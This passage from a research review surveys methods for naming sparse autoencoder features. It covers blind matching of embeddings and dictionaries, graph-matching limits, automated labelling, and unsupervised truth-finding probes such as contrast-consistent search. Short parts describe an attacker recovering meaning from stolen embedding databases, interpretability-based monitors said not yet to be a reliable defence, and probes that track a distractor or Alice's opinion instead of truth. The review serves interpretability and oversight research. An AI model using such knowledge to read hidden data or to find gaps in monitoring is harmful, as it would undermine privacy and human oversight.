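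On average, 15% of captions still ranked closer to an image than its own caption did, compared with 50% for random matching. For CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, the figure was 0.06%. The blind method usually matched an image to a caption for the right kind of scene but not to its own caption, much as co-activation can place a feature in the right group without identifying it.

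### Reading vectors from an unknown model

The most accurate blind matches so far are between models that represent the same kind of text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who steals a database of text embeddings but has neither the texts nor the model that produced them. The attacker knows the texts are in English and can freely use a different embedding model.

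Their program, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors between the two models. It uses the same kind of adversarial training as Conneau and colleagues, and also requires that a vector translated to the other model and back match the original, and that translation preserve similarities between vectors. They trained it on a million short passages for each model, and the two sets shared no passages. It picked out a new vector's counterpart from 8,192 candidates between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the models. For some closely related models this proves little, because their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation.

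Jha and colleagues also used the translated vectors to identify the texts' topics, by comparing each one with the known model's vectors for topic names. The analyst wants to do almost exactly this with features. For tweets, the closest topic was correct 24% to 38% of the time, about as often as when they used a model's own vectors for both the tweets and the topics. The translation seems to have preserved nearly all the information that this method could use.

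The method was less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, it found the right counterpart between 1% and 100% of the time. Its accuracy on one pair of models fell from 92% to 1% when it had only 10,000 passages from one of the models instead of a million. Its training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues selected the best of several runs. When Schnaus and colleagues later averaged over runs, vec2vec ranked 41% of passages ahead of the correct one, not far from chance. Their own method placed the correct passage first almost every time.

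These experiments match texts, which correspond to the rows of a firing record, but the analyst needs to match features, which are its columns. The studies of words, objects and colours are closer to this problem because they match concepts by how each relates to the others.

### Feature matches that are not blind

Researchers have often matched sparse autoencoder features across models, but usually by giving both models the same text. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper by Lan and colleagues, pairs features whose activations correlate on the same tokens. If two features both fire on the 40th, 95th and 312th tokens of a document, they probably represent similar things, so they can be matched through the shared text without comparing their neighbours.

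The same is true of recent work. Suvorikova and colleagues' method can match one feature to several others, which helps when a second dictionary has split it, but it compares either activations on the same documents or decoder directions in the same space. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for four language models by lining up matching stretches of text across them, so that a description written for a feature in one model also applies in the others. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that similarities between inputs usually match better across models when they are computed from sparse features instead of the original vectors. This is encouraging for blind matching, but the measurement requires giving each model the same inputs.

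No published study seems to have matched the features of two dictionaries using only their separate co-activation records.

### How similar must the two systems be?

Mathematicians have studied how much noise a blind match can tolerate. In one standard model, two tables each record the strength of the relation between every pair of $n$ items. The entries are random numbers from a normal distribution, and corresponding entries have correlation $\rho$. The items in one table have been shuffled, and the task is to undo the shuffle.

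A counting argument shows roughly when this is possible. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and when the correlation is weak, each provides about $\rho^2/2$ units of information about the match. Choosing among the $n!$ possible matches takes about $n\ln n$ units. There is enough information only if

$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{2} > n\ln n, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho^2 > \frac{4\ln n}{n}$$

The required correlation is roughly 0.4 for 93 items but only about 0.05 for 16,384 features, because each feature has many more relations to compare. *Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching* (2021) proves that this model has a sharp threshold, above which it is almost always possible to match every item correctly.

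This helps explain why Roads and Love found that structure became more informative as they added concepts. But real tables are harder to match than random ones. LAB's correlation of 0.71 with human judgements was well above 0.4, yet matching failed. The theory assumes that every pair provides new information. Colours vary in only a few ways, so most of the 4,278 distances among 93 colours largely repeat information in the others. The disagreements between two systems are also systematic. Co-occurrence tables have a few very strong dimensions too, so a correlation of 0.05 would probably be far too low for matching a feature dictionary.

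The requirement is different if the analyst uses only strong associations and treats them as links in a network. In the usual model, both networks are incomplete copies of a hidden original, in which any two items have a link with probability $p$. Each copy keeps any given link with probability $s$. *Seeded Graph Matching via Large Neighborhood Statistics* (2018) gives the limit for matching every item in sparse networks as approximately

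$$nps^2 > \ln n$$

The left side is the average number of links per item that appear in both copies. The networks contain no shared evidence about items with no such links, and the expected number of these items is about $n e^{-nps^2}$. With 16,384 features, about 110 would have no shared links if the average were five, and probably at most one would if the average were ten. If each copy kept half the original links, the original network would need an average of about 39 links per feature to reach the limit.

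Even when the tables contain enough information, finding the match may take too long. The exact solver that Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers used could prove that it had found the best match for up to 40 classes. Its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of items, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about ten trillion times as long as 40 classes. *Computational Lower Bounds for Correlated Random Graphs via Algorithmic Contiguity* (2025) describes sharp limits on efficient algorithms for these problems. Faster methods exist for some kinds of network, and matching clusters first, as in the 2026 work on images and captions, avoids much of the search.

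### What a few known pairs add

Known pairs, which mathematicians call seeds, make the task much easier. Suppose an analyst knows what 100 of the 16,384 features represent. They can describe every other feature by its links to those 100, and every other concept in the labelled system by its links to the 100 corresponding concepts. If half of all possible links are present and the two systems agree on 90% of them, a feature will agree with its correct concept on about 90 of the 100 links and with an unrelated concept on about 50, give or take 5. The analyst would therefore be extremely unlikely to confuse the two concepts, and would not need to search through all possible matches.

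*Seeded graph matching for correlated Erdős-Rényi graphs* (2013) proves that in dense random networks, the number of seeds (known pairs) needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of other items. *Exact recovery for seeded graph matching* (2026) describes earlier results in which a small fraction of seeds allows matching where it would otherwise be impossible. Some seeds can be wrong, as long as a constant fraction are right.

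Experiments show the same effect. Using identically spelled words raised accuracy for Greek from almost nothing to 43%. With up to 20 known image-caption pairs, the 2026 method's ranking error was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competing method's, because it combined the pairs with the structure of the unpaired data.

### Where the names come from

Successful blind matches show that many concepts have a position distinctive enough to recognise in a different system, so a feature's relations to other features can be enough to select its name from a list. This goes further than sorting features into subjects or arranging the months in a circle, and it makes identification from co-activation look more achievable than the philosophical arguments suggest.

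Co-activation patterns can't supply the labels for the labelled system. Matching GPT-4's colour judgements to human ones identifies red only because someone knows which entry in the human table is red. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, the attacker can feed any text to the second model and see which vector it produces. The labelled system therefore provides outside information about what the unlabelled features represent, even though it doesn't identify any of them in advance.

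Word co-occurrence counts are an unusually easy labelled system to obtain, because an analyst who receives an anonymous record can compute them from ordinary text. So removing the inputs from a record may hide less than it appears to. But words don't cover everything that features represent. GPT-2 small's feature for day names without a preceding space has no word of its own, and many features have no counterpart even in a second dictionary trained on the same data. A method that matched every feature to a label would give these the wrong names.

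The analyst would also have trouble telling whether a match was right. Every accuracy figure above depends on correct answers that the researchers had held back. Schnaus and colleagues found that blind matching works better when the two systems have more similar geometry, but they acknowledge that measuring this similarity normally requires matched samples. A close fit between the two systems is some evidence of success, but matching every face to its mirror image also gives a close fit.

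Researchers could test the idea directly on features. They could train two dictionaries on the same model, record each dictionary's co-activation patterns on a separate set of text, and hide the labels and decoder directions of one dictionary. After matching features between the dictionaries by co-activation alone, they could use the hidden directions to count how many features had received the right name.

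## What must be added to find concepts without labels?

Blind matching takes feature names from a second, labelled system. Most researchers name features more directly, by having a person or a language model read the text on which they fire. That reader already knows the concepts and supplies the names.

### Ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 65,536 features to analyse large collections of text. They labelled a feature in the usual way, by giving a language model ten random phrases that activate it and ten that don't. The resulting label might be "mentions of dogs".

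The ten non-activating phrases help rule out labels that are too broad. If a feature fires on Arabic script, the label "text" fits the activating phrases but also the other ten. "Right-to-left script" and "non-Latin script" are harder to rule out. If 1% of phrases are in some other non-Latin script, ten random phrases will include one only about 10% of the time.

Researchers can then score the label on texts they did not use to write it. In the method Peng and colleagues describe, a language model marks which texts contain the named concept, and the researchers measure how well its marks agree with the feature's activations. Suppose the feature fires on 40 of 100 new texts, the language model marks 50, and 36 are in both groups. The F1 score is then $2 \times 36/(40+50) = 0.80$.

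A high score shows that a label fits, but other labels may fit equally well. "Arabic script" and "right-to-left script" get different scores only if the test includes text that just one of them describes, such as Hebrew. Labels can also be plainly bad, as Deng and colleagues found with the descriptions of their country features. Jiang and colleagues reused 61,521 existing labels, but wrote new ones for the 200 features that differed most between the outputs of different language models.

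They also used co-activation to look for surprising connections in text. They calculated normalised PMI, which rescales PMI to lie between −1 and 1, for every pair of features. They then kept high-scoring pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings, which removed obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". To test the method, they added ten artificial texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. Using co-activation, they found the relevant features. A language model that searched the same texts for correlations found the odd combinations only some of the time when the order of the texts was shuffled.

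In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language fired with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, features for questions and answers fired with features for software. Reading the texts explained this, because many came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Without labels, the analyst would have had only high-scoring pairs of numbered features and could not have told which pairs were surprising.

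### Naming a feature by its effects

The texts that activate a feature don't show what the model does with it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business and competition. Amplifying it made the model write more about war. Together, the activating texts and the amplified output suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

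They tested two ways of labelling features by their effect on the model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output weights, as Bricken and colleagues did for an Arabic feature, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other amplifies the feature while the model runs on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini then turns each list into a description.

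Gur-Arieh and colleagues then judged the descriptions in two ways. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first set produced higher activations on average. For outputs, the researchers amplified the feature and two random ones, and another language model had to pick the text that matched the description, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

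Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and descriptions based on outputs did better on the output test. For one set of Gemma 2 dictionaries, descriptions from activating texts scored 49% on the output test, compared with 57% for those from the output weights and 55% for those from amplification. Combining all three sources worked best on both tests for nearly every kind of feature. However, the output test is noisy, and language models both wrote and judged the descriptions.

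For 100 features that had passed both tests, the researchers also compared a description based on activating texts with one based on output weights. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different but compatible aspects, for another 23, the output description was more general, and for the remaining 13, they had no clear relation. Even a perfect description of where a feature fires can therefore leave out much of its role.

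Output evidence can also help with features that have no co-activation record. In some Gemma 2 dictionaries, up to 29% of features never fired on the text used to study them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new prompts from the tokens that such features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the silent features tested in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in its MLP layers, which process each token separately. However, output labels rely on the model's vocabulary, and a feature that tracks a token's position in a sentence may not promote any word that describes it.

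Other tools translate a model's activity directly into words, without a dictionary. In December 2025, Anthropic presented Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey reported that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable, while fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. Anthropic was building monitors on such tools and running them in production, but its interpretability team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Like feature labels, even fluent answers from these tools need to be checked against inputs or effects.

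### Comparing features with human annotations

A stricter check uses labels that people assigned before anyone trained the dictionary. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for vision models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used one collection of bird photographs, annotated with details such as the colour and pattern of each body part, and another of everyday scenes, labelled with the objects in them. They trained four types of dictionary, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the vectors that two vision models produce for whole images.

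For each annotated concept, they looked for the feature whose firing best matched it. They then set aside the images that this feature covered and looked for another feature to match the rest, up to three in total. In every type of dictionary, these small groups of features matched the annotations better than single features did. So one human concept often corresponds to several features, and giving each feature its own name may be the wrong goal.

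A match can still be a coincidence. Larger dictionaries with random weights matched the annotations better because they offered more features to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size. Trained dictionaries scored higher than untrained ones, but well below a classifier that learned each concept from labelled examples.

A real match can also be misleading, since a feature that fires on birds with spotted breasts might be responding to the species or the background. To separate these possibilities, the researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in only one respect. For example, they changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted and kept its pose and surroundings. They scored the result as

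$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the change in how often the features for the added attribute fire, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same change for the removed attribute. Suppose the "spotted" features fire on 20 of 100 original images and 70 of the edited ones, while the "solid" features fall from 60 to 30. The score is $0.50 - (-0.30) = 0.80$, out of a maximum of 2.

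In top-k dictionaries trained on the birds, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, three of the four types of dictionary also scored worse on edited pairs at large sizes, even though their matching had improved. Larger dictionaries may therefore contain more features that accompany a concept without responding to it. An analyst can't tell these from features that do respond to the concept by looking at joint firing, because the two differ only when someone separates things that normally occur together.

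These experiments used vision models, so the results may differ for text. They also tested only concepts that the annotators had thought to record.

### Discovering what nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher can't specify in advance which concept will answer the question, though the concept itself may be a familiar one, such as surprise.

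They draw this distinction to explain why the evidence on dictionaries looks contradictory. In work they review, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used dictionary features did not beat those that used the model's activations directly. This makes sense, since a dictionary's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations. Prompting and further training also worked better than dictionary features for steering a model towards a chosen concept.

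In the successful cases, researchers wanted a list of candidates. Movva and colleagues looked for features that predicted how much engagement a news headline received, then labelled those features. In another study, a model wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". Researchers found a "rabbit" feature already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. It would have been hard to guess beforehand which concept to look for.

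Discovery also tolerates unreliable features better than detection does. Once a feature has a label, researchers can mark headlines for that concept directly, without using the feature's activations, and test whether the concept predicts engagement. A feature that misses half the relevant headlines therefore does little harm. This argument is persuasive about false discoveries but doesn't help with missed ones, because researchers have nothing to check if the dictionary has no feature for an important concept. Dictionaries from different training runs often contain different features.

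Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important, and that dictionaries are starting to do better on them. Their argument also depends on the labelling step. If engagement figures were attached to an anonymous record, an analyst could find that feature 812 predicts engagement and hypothesize that headlines with this feature attract more readers. But nobody could use or test that hypothesis without knowing what the feature represents.

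### Looking for truth by its logic

Truth is a known concept, but people can't always label it reliably, especially on questions too hard for them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth in a model's activations by its logical structure. Their method, contrast-consistent search, is the closest parallel to identifying a concept from relations alone.

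They turned each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They recorded the model's activations for both and subtracted the average for each ending, to remove the difference between "Yes" and "No" themselves. They then trained a probe to assign each statement a probability $p$ of being true. Writing $x^+$ for the "Yes" statement and $x^-$ for the "No" statement, the probe minimises

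$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The probe could meet this condition by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, which the right-hand term prevents. Neither term uses the correct answers.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct answers gave 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put a series of false answers before each question, one model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while their method's accuracy on that model stayed above 82%.

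The formula gives a perfectly consistent probe the same loss if "true" and "false" are exchanged throughout, a symmetry that resembles reversing the months of the year. Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which group to call true, but they also proposed a way to decide without those answers. Joining two statements that have opposite truth values with "and" gives a false statement, so the group the probe puts it in must be the false one.

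This works only because the researcher knows what "and" means. Swapping true and false also swaps the roles of "and" and "or", since joining the same two statements with "or" gives a true statement. Someone who didn't know which word was which could not tell true from false by logical structure alone.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, identified a more serious problem. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, written as 1 or 0, such as whether the question has an even number of words. Now define a probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$. Its loss is

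$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0$$

because $h$ is either 1 or 0. The probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but it has nothing to do with truth. Ten questions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers, and every one of them has a loss of zero. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the result of Locatello and colleagues that disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions.

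The proof shows only that such probes exist. A simple probe might not be able to express most of them, and training might still favour probes that track truth. The researchers therefore tested what probes learn in practice, using film reviews that the language model Chinchilla had to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Two simpler unsupervised methods distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many of the contrast-consistent probes, some perfectly.

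In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Another version only implied Alice's opinion, by explaining that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her answers about companies, even though they differed from the others only in their random starting values. The simpler methods mostly did not predict her answers.

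Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong name for what the probes found. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the explicit version, a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. They had the inputs and activations and controlled the prompts, but still could not determine which concept the probe represented.

The parallel with co-activation is only partial. Consistency under negation is a very weak condition because any property of a question can satisfy it. A co-activation record contains thousands of measurements for each feature, and the earlier matching experiments suggest that these can sometimes single out a concept. The proof therefore doesn't show that co-activation must fail, but the experiments accompanying it illustrate a danger for both methods, that a search for structure may find whatever is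 most prominent.

### Attempts at repair

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove such distractions by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If prompts with "Banana" form one cluster and prompts with "Shed" another, normalising should remove the difference between the two clusters.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, use a richer condition in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They search for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, while ruling out simple contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both being labeled true. On tests of mathematical correctness and truthfulness, the method performed as well as training on correct labels.

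Wen and colleagues also designed a task to defeat their method. The model had to choose the better of two poems, and the "correct" choice was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing about the idea of a good poem implies a preference for mentions of the sun. They conclude that their method works only for concepts already salient to the model.

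These methods therefore work largely because of the model's prior training. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the search for coherent labels as unsupervised but the full training pipeline as semi-supervised. A pretrained model was trained on a vast amount of text in which people use words such as "true" and "correct", and the search draws on what the model learned from it.

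Newer tests suggest that prominence is still a problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods on political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Even when they asked for accuracy, nearly every method's predictions matched political leaning more closely. Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only in some cases.

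One of those cases shows how useful labels from a very different task can be. Canavan and colleagues wanted to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. In a large model, a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, while no other method exceeded 75%. In a smaller model, the same approach reached only 67%. The researchers warn that without correct answers to check against, a failure could go unnoticed.

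### Spreading a few labels

An analyst with a co-activation record could also try to use a few labelled features to label the rest. Label spreading, a standard technique for networks, starts with some labelled items and repeatedly gives each unlabelled item the weighted average of its neighbours' labels. For example, an unlabelled feature with a link of strength 3 to "Arabic script" and one of strength 1 to "religion" would score 75% for "Arabic script" and 25% for "religion".

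This assumes that neighbours share a label, which is often reasonable for broad subjects but usually wrong for individual concepts. The unlabelled feature in the example might represent Arabic grammar or quotations from the Quran. In the artificial texts of Jiang and colleagues, the emoji features would get the label "Croatian", and in the internet comments, features for religion could get the label "offensive language".

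More labels would reduce these errors, but spreading only copies the labels it starts with. If the analyst started with labels for 100 of 16,384 features, the whole dictionary would have at most 100 different labels. To give the other features their own labels, the analyst would need new candidates, either from a list of concepts with known co-occurrence patterns or from the texts on which the features fire.
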